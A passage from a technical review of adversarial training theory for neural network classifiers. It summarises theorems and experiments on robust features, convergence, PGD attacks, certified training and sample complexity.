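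The exponent 1.75 may well come from the method of proof. An $\ell_\infty$ change of $\varepsilon$ can shift each active pair by about $k\varepsilon$ through its mixture. With $k$ active pairs and noise of size $1/\sqrt k$, the same estimate as before puts the error of the linear formula at

$$\frac{k\,(k\varepsilon)^2}{1/\sqrt k}=k^{3.5}\varepsilon^2,$$

and this is small only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/k^{1.75}$. A proof that didn't need the network to be nearly linear might reach a larger radius.

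Each dictionary vector must also be concentrated on few coordinates, as the coordinate axes are. If each vector were spread evenly over all 10,000 coordinates, the absolute values of its entries would add up to 100, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The main text states the result for $k$ between a small power of $d$ and $d^{0.399}$, but when $k$ is below about $d^{1/3}$, the gap depends on the heuristic estimate.

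Even so, the proven radius is far larger than the radius in the lower bound for the neural tangent kernel, which can be as small as $1/k^{100}$. Adversarial training of the hidden layer therefore makes the network robust on this data at a radius where no choice of weights could make the kernel model robust.

### Starting from a clean-trained network

The theorems don't cover adversarial training from random weights, which is how engineers usually start. Allen-Zhu and Li say that starting from clean-trained weights does no harm in practice. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-34 reached a robust accuracy of 46.0% from clean-trained weights and 45.7% from random ones, against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255. The clean start also lets them compare each neuron before and after adversarial training. Networks trained from separate random starts can compute similar functions with quite different neurons, which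 would make it hard to tell which part of a feature had changed.

They expect adversarial training from a random initialization to avoid the mixtures from the outset. The gradient calculation makes this plausible, but they haven't proved it. Their proof that neurons specialize in single dictionary vectors uses unperturbed inputs, and it would have to be redone for adversarial inputs, which change with the network.

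*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses the same account in arguing that clean training can help adversarial training, since a clean-trained network already contains a large portion of the robust features. (It describes $k$ as the number of image categories, but in the theorem $k$ is the number of active dictionary vectors.)

The order of the two phases matters. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that clean training would add mixtures even to a network whose neurons began as exact dictionary vectors. Returning to clean training after adversarial training should therefore make the network fragile again.

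### Data with rare robust features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study data on which clean training goes wrong more thoroughly. Their input resembles an image cut into patches. Each class $y$ has a robust feature $u_y$ and a non-robust feature $v_y$, all of them orthogonal vectors of length 1. Every patch of an input from class $y$ is either

$$\alpha\,u_y+\text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\beta\,v_y+\text{noise}.$$

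The robust feature $u_y$ is strong but appears in few patches, such as the ears of a cat, while the non-robust feature $v_y$ is weak but appears in most, such as a faint texture. An attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, which is larger than $\beta$ but much smaller than $\alpha$. This is enough to erase $v_y$ from every patch and insert the non-robust feature of another class, but not to remove $u_y$.

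The task is multiclass, and the theorems take $d$ to be a large power of the number of classes, so they don't directly cover two classes. The network is also not quite a ReLU network. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch, and its output for class $i$ is

$$F_i(X)=\sum_{r}\sum_{p}\phi(w_{i,r}\cdot x_p).$$

Here $x_p$ is patch $p$, and $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs, proportional to $z^3$ for small positive inputs $z$, and linear for larger inputs. The network predicts the class with the largest output.

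Both robust and fragile networks fit such data. A network with one filter per class can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero with its filters along either $u_i$ or $v_i$. The robust error tends to 0 for filters along $u_i$ and to 1 for filters along $v_i$.

Clean training chooses $v_i$, and the reason is a race between the two features. Write $A$ and $B$ for a filter's components along $u_i$ and $v_i$. Near initialization the filters respond with a cube, so

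$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^2\sum_{\text{robust}}\alpha^3,\qquad \frac{dB}{dt}\propto B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust}}\beta^3 .$$

Li and Li assume that the sum is much larger for the non-robust patches than for the robust ones. If $\alpha$ is ten times $\beta$, this requires more than 1,000 non-robust patches for every robust one.

The simulation has two classes, one robust patch with $\alpha=2$ and 15 non-robust patches with $\beta=1$, so $\sum\alpha^3=8$ and $\sum\beta^3=15$. If both components start equal, $B$ grows without limit in the equations by the time $A$ has about doubled. In the actual network, $B$ reaches the linear part of $\phi$ and the loss falls, leaving little gradient to increase $A$. Theorem 4.3 accordingly gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. This result depends on the cube. With a plain ReLU, both components would grow steadily from the start,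 at rates in the ratio of $\sum\alpha$ to $\sum\beta$, so clean training would learn some of the robust feature too.

Adversarial training changes which features dominate by weakening the features in the training inputs. Each attack takes one gradient step on the input, capped at $\varepsilon$. The weights start out random and very small, so the gradients and attacks are also small, and the network at first learns the non-robust features much as in clean training. Once $B$ is large enough for the attack to cancel $\beta$ completely, the non-robust patches stop increasing $B$. A robust patch keeps a strength of at least $\alpha-\varepsilon$, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually dominates. Theorem 4.4 shows that the final network classifies nearly all new examples correctly under every perturbation up to $\varepsilon$.

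In the simulation, with $\varepsilon=1.2$, a fully attacked robust patch still contributes $0.8^3\approx0.5$ to the sum, compared with 8 on clean data. Robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 of 1,000, although clean accuracy was already perfect, and then began to rise. This delay probably depends on the attack. FGM takes its full step however small the gradient is, so it would probably hold back the non-robust features much earlier.

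Li and Li looked for the same shift in deep image classifiers. They made two versions of each image. The first matched the original in a clean-trained network's internal representation, and the second matched it in an adversarially trained network's. They treated the first as containing non-robust features and the second as containing robust features. The table gives the percentage of images that newly trained networks classified correctly.

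| Data | Training | Clean images | Under attack | Non-robust versions | Robust versions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Clean | 99.6 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 44.6 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.4 | 94.4 | 39.5 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 95.7 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.3 | 45.1 | 10.9 | 67.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Clean | 96.8 | 0.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Adversarial | 92.0 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 77.0 |

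All the changes go in the predicted direction, but the test is partly circular because an adversarially trained network defines which features count as robust. The sizes of the changes fit the theory less well. On CIFAR-10, clean training already gave 61% accuracy on the robust versions (guessing gives 10%), and adversarial training added less than seven percentage points. Most of the change was the loss of the non-robust features.

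They also attacked a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, using perturbations designed to imitate another class's features. Perturbations that imitated non-robust features produced the intended wrong label in 54% to 80% of cases, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 1% to 11% for those that imitated robust features.

Both positive theories assume that the network can represent a robust feature for every example. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* analyses a two-layer, two-class network with a cubic activation that cannot respond to the robust feature of a few training examples. A second network, the teacher, supplies the training labels as probabilities. If the teacher is confident about those examples, the trained network memorizes their noise, which eventually overpowers the robust signal it has learned. The memorization stays small if the teacher is uncertain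 about them. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to a perfectly confident teacher, so a few such examples could also spoil the robustness of a network trained that way.

### Cleaning a feature or switching to another

The two theories differ on what clean training leaves for adversarial training to do. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the robust feature is already the largest part of each important neuron after clean training, and the harmful part is a small component added to it. In Li and Li's, the harmful feature is the largest part, and the robust one has hardly grown since initialization. Both theorems can be true because they assume different data, and which one better describes a given network has to be tested empirically.

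A direct test would be to delete the vulnerable component from a clean-trained network without further training. If the sparse coding account holds, clean accuracy should hardly change and robust accuracy should rise, because what remains is close to the pure network. If the patch account holds, deletion leaves the filters close to their random starting values, so the outputs shrink to nearly zero and the training loss rises again.

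One can also adversarially train a network already trained on clean data and compare each neuron's weights before and after. Cleaning leaves the two vectors nearly parallel, while a switch from $v_i$ to $u_i$ would turn the vector by almost 90 degrees. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest a cosine of 0.8 or more as a sign of cleaning, and report that AlexNet and ResNet image classifiers behave this way. The comparison works only if training stops soon after the network becomes robust. With longer training, two neurons can exchange roles, which would look like a switch even if the set of features hadn't changed.

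Such tests are easiest when the experimenter knows the features in advance. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. Thirty of the features were 30 times stronger than the other 70. After adversarial training, the weights of exactly the 70 weak features had fallen almost to zero at all four sparsity levels tested. At the two sparsest levels, ordinary training kept all 100 features.

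The networks had therefore already learned the strong features without adversarial training, and adversarial training removed the weak ones entirely. This resembles the CIFAR-10 figures, where most of the change was also a loss, but it differs from cleaning a feature or switching to a new one. The attack made this outcome likely because its perturbations were, by a rough estimate, five times as large as a weak feature. The networks also had to reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so every feature mattered, whereas a classifier needs to keep only the features that help it predict the label.

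## Does the attack used during training have to be strong?

Adversarial training can converge with almost any attack, but the guarantee covers only the perturbations that attack produces. A guarantee against every perturbation also needs a reason to believe that the attack comes close to the worst one. A single FGM step comes close on sparse coding data. But in general the loss is not concave in the perturbation, so PGD can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse perturbation.

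### Convergence against an arbitrary attack

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, allow the attack to be any rule that takes the current weights and a training example and returns a point in the allowed region. Let $L_A(W)$ be the training loss at the points that attack $A$ returns, and $L_*(W)$ the loss at the worst allowed points. For a two-layer network with a smooth activation, they prove that some step $t$ of adversarial training satisfies

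$$L_A(W_t)\ \le\ \min_{\|W-W_0\|\le R}L_*(W)+\varepsilon$$

with high probability, if the width is at least of order $R^4/\varepsilon^2$. With $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about a million neurons, ignoring constants. For ReLU networks, their proof also requires moving the weights back towards their starting values after each step.

The argument comes from online learning. In each round an opponent picks a loss function, and the learner incurs the loss at its current weights and takes a gradient step. If the loss functions are convex, the learner's average loss soon comes close to that of the best fixed weights. Here the attack is the opponent, and the losses are nearly convex because a very wide network close to initialization is almost linear in its weights. The best fixed weights $W_*$ have a loss of at most $L_*(W_*)$ whatever points the attack returns, so the proof doesn't require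 a strong attack. A weak attack makes the left side of the inequality smaller and less informative.

The bound is useful only if a robust network exists within distance $R$ of the starting weights. Gao and colleagues assume that the neural tangent kernel can fit the training labels throughout every perturbation region, but they don't say how large $R$ must be for this. For one activation, the squared ReLU, they prove that such a fit exists and give an explicit width of order $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$, up to a logarithm and a factor that depends on the data. For an image of 784 pixels and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is $10^{785}$ neurons.

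Robustness requires some extra width. Gao and colleagues also show that if a family of classifiers can robustly fit every labelling of $n$ points, even when the perturbation balls almost touch, its VC dimension is at least of order $nd$. A two-layer network with $m$ neurons has about $md$ weights and a VC dimension of about $md$, up to a logarithm. It therefore needs about $n$ neurons to fit the points robustly, compared with about $n/d$ without robustness.

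### From exponential to polynomial width

In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on $d$ for ordinary ReLU networks. They scale the inputs to length 1 and assume that any two training inputs, even with the same label, are at least $\Delta$ apart, where $\Delta>2r$ and $r$ is the attack radius. With $g=\Delta(\Delta-2r)$, the required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/g}$. Adversarial training then brings the training loss under the chosen attack below $\varepsilon$ at some step, without projecting the weights.

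Their main task was to find a robust network near initialization. They begin with the function

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,p(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $p$ is a polynomial that approximates a step. For inputs of length 1, a perturbed copy of $x_i$ has an inner product of at least $1-r^2/2$ with $x_i$ and at most $1-(\Delta-r)^2/2$ with any other training input. If $p$ is close to 1 above the higher value and close to 0 below the lower one, only the right term of the sum responds, and $f^*$ returns the right label. The two values differ by exactly $g/2$. A polynomial that rises across such a gap with an error of order $\varepsilon/n$ needs a degree of only about $\frac1g\ln\frac n\varepsilon$, whatever the input dimension.

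Next, they write $p(x_i\cdot x)$ as an average over random neurons, each of which contributes a bounded amount when it is on. A wide network has enough random neurons to reproduce this average if each weight vector moves slightly. Finally, they show the linear approximation to the network holds for all inputs on the sphere at once. It fails at a single input with probability at most about $e^{-m^{1/3}}$, so with a width polynomial in $d$ it is likely to hold at every point of a fine grid of inputs.

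The required width is polynomial only if $g$ stays fixed, and the exponents are very large. For random inputs $\Delta$ is about 1.22, so $r=0.05$ gives $g\approx1.38$. With 1,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof uses a polynomial of degree up to 228 and bounds its coefficients only by about $10^{412}$. Larger coefficients require larger movements of the weights. If $R$ measures this movement, the linear approximation needs a width above about $R^{12}$, which is a trillion neurons at $R=10$. Zhang and colleagues point out that their bound doesn't reduce to the much smaller width for clean training when $r$ shrinks to zero.

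### Why lazily trained networks can still be fragile

Wang and colleagues proved that lazily trained ReLU networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations with a radius of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.036 at 784 pixels, ignoring constants. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows any radius below $\Delta/2$, which is about 0.6 for random inputs. The two results seem to contradict each other because both concern wide networks close to a random initialization.

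Wang and colleagues suggest that their result conflicts with the 2019 result because the assumption of a robust fit may be false. They also note that the convergence theorem bounds only the training loss, while their own theorem concerns new examples. This difference can't resolve the conflict by itself, because their theorem holds for every data distribution on the sphere, including the one that picks a training example at random. It therefore limits robust accuracy on the training set too.

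The results differ in how far the weights can move. The lazy-training theorem allows each weight vector to move by $C_0/\sqrt m$, while Zhang and colleagues allow $R/m^{1/6}$ in the same units. With a trillion neurons and $C_0=R=10$, these limits are 0.00001 and 0.1. By the earlier estimate, cancelling the linear part of the initial function takes a movement of about $\sqrt d/\sqrt m$. At 784 pixels this is 0.00003, which is more than the first limit allows but less than the second. With Zhang and colleagues' output weights, the initial function also shrinks to zero as the width grows, so it contributes almost nothing to the trained network's slope.

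Gao and colleagues avoid the initial fragility differently. They start the neurons in pairs with the same hidden weights and opposite output weights, so the initial network is zero everywhere and has no slope. Wang and colleagues say this difference may be unimportant, but their proof relies on an initial slope of order $\sqrt d$ that training can't remove. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt that a robust fit exists near a paired start, and Gao and colleagues prove that one exists for the squared ReLU.

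Neither convergence theorem covers new examples. The function $f^*$ is close to zero at any input far from all the training points, so its robustness on the training set implies nothing about its predictions on other inputs.

### Reflecting the loss

The convergence theorems also leave out how the attack works. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) analyses PGD on an untrained two-layer network with softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU. PGD comes close to a local maximum of the squared loss in polynomially many steps if the perturbations are small and the width is of order $d^{5/2}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For 784-pixel images, that is about 17 million neurons. A perturbation with higher loss may still exist elsewhere, and the result does not extend to trained weights.

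Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, proved a guarantee for PGD that also applies during training, after a change to the attack's loss. An attacker wants to raise the 0/1 loss, which is 1 if $q=yf(x)$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The logistic loss $\ell(q)$, divided by $\log2$, is an upper bound on it. This suits training, because lowering an upper bound also limits the error. But raising an upper bound doesn't force the error up. Mianjy and Arora therefore let the attack maximize the reflected loss

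$$\ell_-(q)=-\ell(-q)=-\log(1+e^{q}),$$

which is concave in $q$ and lies below the 0/1 loss. The weight updates still use the ordinary loss.

With two classes, the ordinary and reflected losses have the same worst perturbation, because both are largest where $q$ is smallest. Their gradients differ in size. The ordinary loss has a slope of size $1/(1+e^q)$, which is about 0.00005 at $q=10$, so PGD with a fixed step size barely moves away from a confidently classified example. At the same point, the slope of the reflected loss has size $1/(1+e^{-q})$, which is almost 1. An attack that normalizes the gradient, or uses only its signs, takes the same path with either loss.

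With more classes, the worst perturbations can differ. In Mianjy and Arora's example, a classifier gives three classes scores of 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker can change these scores directly by a vector of length up to 0.7078. This is just enough to change the prediction by moving the top two scores towards each other. A full step along the gradient of the ordinary loss uses some of that length to raise the third score. The resulting scores are about 2.44, 2.41 and 1.15, so the prediction stays the same.

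### What the guarantee for PGD covers

Their networks have leaky ReLU neurons, which output $\max(\alpha z,z)$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and so never switch off completely. The output weights are fixed at $\pm\kappa$, and $\|W\|$ is the length of all the hidden weights together. A perturbation is $\beta$-effective if it brings $yf$ down to $-\beta\|W\|$ or lower, a clear mistake and not a marginal one. Suppose that an example has such a perturbation for some

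$$\beta\ge2r(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m.$$

Write $q_*$ for the value of $yf$ at that perturbation, $q_{\text{PGD}}$ for its value at the best point PGD visits, and $s(q)=1/(1+e^q)$. After $T$ attack steps of size $\eta\le1/(\kappa^2m\|W\|^2)$, Mianjy and Arora prove that

$$s(q_*)\le2\,s(q_{\text{PGD}})+\frac{4r^2}{\eta T}.$$

Since $q_*$ is negative, $s(q_*)$ is above $1/2$, so a long attack makes $s(q_{\text{PGD}})$ at least about $1/4$, which means $q_{\text{PGD}}$ is at most about $\ln3\approx1.1$. PGD may therefore fail to flip the label, but it still finds a point where the network is not confident. If training makes $s(q_{\text{PGD}})$ small for nearly all examples, few of them can have an effective perturbation.

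The condition on $\beta$ is very restrictive. The output can't change by more than $\kappa\sqrt m\,\|W\|$ per unit of distance, so a perturbation of a correctly classified example can't bring $yf$ below $-r\kappa\sqrt m\,\|W\|$. An effective perturbation must bring $yf$ to $2(1-\alpha)$ times that value, which is impossible if the slope $\alpha$ is below $1/2$. Engineers usually choose a slope near 0.01. For networks with $\alpha$ below $1/2$, the theorem therefore counts only examples that the network misclassifies without an attack. Mianjy and Arora add a corollary for arbitrarily small $\beta$, but it shrinks $\kappa$, which shrinks the outputs in the same proportion. If $\alpha=1$, the network is linear, the condition disappears, and the guarantee covers every perturbation.

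### Linearly separable data

The full training theorem assumes that a linear classifier separates the data with a margin. After scaling the inputs to length at most 1, there must be a vector $u$ of length 1 with $y\,u\cdot x\ge\gamma$ for every example, and the attack radius must be below $\gamma$. Let $\omega$ be a bound on the initial $\|W\|$. Then, within

$$\frac{64(1+r)^2\,(1+\omega\gamma\alpha\kappa\sqrt m\,\varepsilon)}{(\gamma-r)^2\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

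training steps, some network has an expected probability of at most $2\varepsilon$ that a new example has a $\beta$-effective perturbation. The theorem holds for any width and any bounded initialization, without lazy training.

Each training step uses a fresh example, so the formula also bounds the number of examples. For $\gamma=0.2$, $r=0.1$, $\alpha=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, with $\omega$ and $\kappa\sqrt m$ equal to 1, the bound is about 5.5 million. The attacks need extra computation, which increases as the weights grow. In the worst case, they take a total of order $(\gamma-r)^{-4}\varepsilon^{-5}$ gradient steps on the inputs.

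The training part of the proof works for any attack that stays within the radius $r$. A perturbed example still satisfies $y\,u\cdot(x+\delta)\ge\gamma-r$, so every update moves the weights towards a network whose neurons all point along $u$ or $-u$. Every neuron contributes to this movement because a leaky neuron has a slope of at least $\alpha$. The alignment with $u$ grows in proportion to the accumulated values of $s$, while the length of the weights grows at most like the square root of the number of steps. The alignment can't exceed the length, so $s$ must become small. This is the classical argument for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. The strength of the attack matters only for what one can conclude from a small $s$.

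On such data the linear classifier $u\cdot x$ is robust at every radius below $\gamma$. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that this makes a neural network unnecessary, and present the result as a basic case that nobody had proved. The assumption also limits the radius. For $K$ orthogonal cluster centres of length 1, the largest margin of any linear classifier without a bias is $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters. Clean training already reaches that radius by feature averaging, while the largest possible radius is about 0.71. The theorem therefore does not cover the radii where adversarial training would be most useful on clustered data.

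### How much attack strength mattered in experiments

Mianjy and Arora trained ReLU networks with 100 neurons to tell MNIST 0s from 1s. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks misclassified under PGD attacks, averaged over ten runs. The radius is 2 for the $\ell_2$ attacks and 0.1 for the $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Training | $\ell_2$, ordinary loss | $\ell_2$, reflected loss | $\ell_\infty$, ordinary loss | $\ell_\infty$, reflected loss |
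|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 28.6 |
| $\ell_2$ attack, ordinary loss | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| $\ell_2$ attack, reflected loss | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, ordinary loss | 0.3 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, reflected loss | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The ordinary $\ell_2$ attack causes few errors in the clean-trained network, but under the stronger reflected attack the network misclassifies 25.6% of the images. Training with the ordinary attack reduces the error rate under the reflected attack to 3.4%, and training with the reflected attack reduces it to 0.8%. Attacks based on the signs of the gradient gave almost identical results with either loss, as the comparison of slopes predicts.

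On CIFAR-10, Mianjy and Arora trained a deep residual network with PGD attacks of size 8/255 and tested it with a 50-step attack of the same size. Reflecting the loss made almost no difference, but the number of attack steps during training did. With the ordinary loss, robust accuracy rose from 20% with two steps to 34% with four and 49% with 16, and using 32 steps brought no further gain. If the step size was the same in every run, two steps may have been too few to reach the edge of the allowed region.

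### Training without an attack

Training can instead minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which requires no attack. Interval bound propagation computes such a bound neuron by neuron. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $r$, the input to neuron $j$ stays within $r\|w_j\|_1$ of $w_j\cdot x$. The method takes the worst value for each neuron and adds up the results, even though there may be no single perturbation that is worst for all of them.

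*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that gradient flow on this bound reaches zero training error for wide two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, so that every training example has a certificate. But the theorem requires the radius $r$ to be at most of order $1/(d^{2.5}n^3)$, ignoring factors that depend on the data and the confidence level. With 784 pixels and 1,000 images, this is around $10^{-16}$, far less than one brightness level of a pixel. The analysis gives no guarantee for a larger radius, however wide the network is.

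*Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) turns the whole problem into a convex one, which has no bad local minima. It builds on Pilanci and Ergen's result for clean training. On a fixed training set, a neuron without a bias has only finitely many on-off patterns, and for each pattern its outputs are linear in its weights. One can therefore list all the patterns, give each its own weight vectors, and solve for all the vectors together.

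To make the network robust, Bai and colleagues require that no neuron switches on or off within any training example's perturbation region. The output near $x_i$ is then linear with some slope $\theta_i$, and the formula for linear classifiers gives its worst value exactly:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}y_if(x_i+\delta)=y_i\,\theta_i\cdot x_i-r\|\theta_i\|_1.$$

They insert this into the hinge loss $\max(0,1-q)$, and the result is convex in the weights. It is only an upper bound on the true adversarial training problem, because it excludes networks whose neurons switch on or off inside a perturbation region.

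The exact method is impractical because the list of patterns is so long. For the clean problem with squared loss, a standard solver needs on the order of $d^3\rho^3(n/\rho)^{3\rho}$ operations, where $\rho$ is the rank of the data matrix. For 581 examples with only five features, that is about $10^{35}$ operations. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, therefore sample a subset of the patterns and show that the number needed grows only linearly with $n$. For 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns give 90% confidence that adding one more would have at most a 10% chance of lowering the clean training loss. This guarantee does not bound the gap to the exact optimum. Their faster solver takes about $n^2d^2$ operations per iteration, compared with $mnd$ for a pass of ordinary gradient descent.

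In the 2021 experiments, the convex method needed no more than 36 patterns to beat PGD training on 600 small images from two CIFAR-10 categories, with 66.8% accuracy under PGD attack compared with 62.4%. It also reached a lower training objective, 0.65 compared with 0.82, so gradient descent had not found the best robust network. On a medical data set with five features, the convex method took 38 seconds of computing time and PGD training took 143, with similar accuracy.

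Without adversarial examples, better optimization instead reduced robustness. On the images, the convex version of clean training reached a far lower training loss and slightly higher clean accuracy than gradient descent, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.4%, compared with 45.6% for gradient descent.

The convex problem is exact for quadratic activations. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) replaces ReLU with a rough approximation, $0.09z^2+0.5z+0.47$. This makes the output a quadratic function of the input, so its worst value in an $\ell_2$ ball can be computed exactly even when the function is not concave. The resulting convex program has the same optimum as adversarial training with a perfect attack, and $2(d+1)$ neurons are enough to reach it. On a small breast cancer data set, accuracy under an FGSM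 attack of size 0.9 was 76% with this method and 15% after clean training. For ReLU networks, the paper replaces the constraints on switching with penalties, which makes larger problems feasible but gives up the strict upper bound.

The table compares the theorems. All except Mianjy and Arora's concern only the training set.

| Work | Guarantee | Attack in training | Data assumption | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
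| Gao and colleagues | Loss under the attack within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case loss near initialization | Any | For a small loss, the kernel must fit the data robustly | $R^4/\varepsilon^2$, with $R$ possibly exponential in $d$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss under the attack at most $\varepsilon$ | Any | Inputs more than $2r$ apart | Polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\varepsilon)^{1/g}$ |
| Mianjy and Arora | Few new examples with a $\beta$-effective perturbation | PGD on the reflected loss | Linear margin above $r$ | Any |
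| Wang and colleagues (interval bounds) | Every training example certified | None | No two perturbed inputs parallel, tiny $r$ | Polynomial in $d$ and $n$ |
| Bai and colleagues | Lowest value of an upper bound on the worst-case loss | None | None | As many neurons as the convex solution uses |
| Kuelbs and colleagues | Lowest worst-case loss, quadratic activation | None | None | $2(d+1)$ is enough |

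## How many examples and training steps does robustness take?

Most convergence theorems for adversarial training concern only the training set, so they do not establish how many examples a network needs to resist attacks on new examples. Any learner needs a minimum number of examples to be robust, however much computing time it has. A network trained by gradient descent may need more than that minimum, and it also needs enough training steps to reach a robust solution.

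### The fewest examples any learner needs

Robust learning can take many more examples than clean learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation $\sigma$, which is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A linear classifier with weights $w=yx$, computed from a single labelled example $(x,y)$, has 99% clean accuracy. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\varepsilon\le1/4$, averaging $yx$ over about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples gives a robust classifier, and no learning algorithm succeeds with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\ln d$.

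Suppose $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$ and every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The signal in each coordinate is only a fifth of the noise, but it adds up across coordinates, so the classifier built from one example mislabels fewer than one new input in 10,000. Its weights are mostly noise, however, with a typical size of about 4, of which the signal contributes only 1. When an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.25, the effect on the classifier's output is proportional to the full size of the weights, including the noise, and robust accuracy drops to about 47%. With four examples, the noise in the weights halves and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

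At this size, the gap is between one example and four. The gap grows like $\sqrt d$, but ignoring constants, at $\varepsilon=0.25$ it reaches a factor of 100 only when $d$ is about 2.6 million.

The gap also depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need up to about $\sqrt d$ examples, ignoring logarithms. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no extra examples. A two-layer ReLU network can do this rounding with two neurons per coordinate and a constant. Schmidt and colleagues thought this might explain why robust training worked so much better on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the network they trained in 2018 had a robust test accuracy of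 47%, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy.

### A benchmark for the worst case

If one asks instead for a guarantee that holds for every data distribution, robustness costs nothing extra. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved this for any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension $h$, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) If some member of the family is perfectly robust, then

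$$n=O\!\left(\frac{h+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma}\right)$$

examples are enough to reach a robust error of $\gamma$ with probability $1-\delta$. If no member is, the denominator becomes $\gamma^2$ and the guarantee is relative to the best member. Both rates match those of clean learning up to constants, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. The best earlier bound could be exponential in $h$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had obtained the first of the two rates slightly earlier by a different proof.

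The method predicts by majority vote over classifiers, one for each subset of the training set. Each is a classifier in the family with the fewest robust errors on its subset. Suppose some classifier in the family fits the whole training set robustly, and the vote without example $i$ fails at some perturbation $z_i$ of that example. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without example $i$ are wrong at $z_i$. Every classifier trained with example $i$ is correct at $z_i$, because it fits that example under all perturbations.

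A classifier that is wrong at $r$ such points must therefore have been trained on a subset that contains none of those $r$ examples, and only a fraction $2^{-r}$ of the subsets leave them all out. But a family of VC dimension $h$ can produce only about $(eq/h)^h$ patterns of errors on $q$ points, so some pattern with many errors must occur often. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that these two facts are compatible only if $q\le60h$. On average, then, a left-out example has a robust error of at most $60h/n$.

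This does not contradict the Gaussian example, which is unusually easy for clean learning. Linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the worst-case rate for an error of 1% is on the order of a million examples, with or without an attacker. The difference between one example and four is negligible on that scale. For a two-layer network with 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs, $h$ is about a million, up to a logarithmic factor, and the bound $60h/n$ reaches 1% at six billion examples. Yet when the data form 100 tight clusters with orthogonal centres, about 520 random examples are enough on average to include one from every cluster, and the nearest-neighbour rule is then robust.

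The rate also does not apply to ordinary adversarial training, which produces a single network. For some families with VC dimension 1, no learner that must output a member of the family can learn robustly. Montasser also proved that the number of classifiers in the vote can matter. For some families, a learner that can only request classifiers with the fewest robust errors may need up to $2^{h+1}-1$ requests. With fewer, its robust error can exceed 20% no matter how much data it has. Even when a few votes suffice, a majority vote of several two-layer networks is not itself a two-layer network, because taking each network's sign requires another layer.

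### Examples and steps for a trained network

A training method is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the final weights. The network then can't depend much on any single example, so its loss on new examples stays close to its training loss. Zhang, Wang and Arora (2024), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks*, bounded the stability of adversarial training for two-layer networks with a smooth activation, such as a smoothed ReLU. The output weights are fixed at size $1/\sqrt m$. If two training sets differ in one example, then after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ the two sets of weights are at most

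$$O\!\left(\eta\sqrt T+\frac{\eta T}{n}+\sqrt{\beta\,\eta T}\right)$$

apart, where $\beta$ is the most by which the attack's loss falls short of the worst possible loss.

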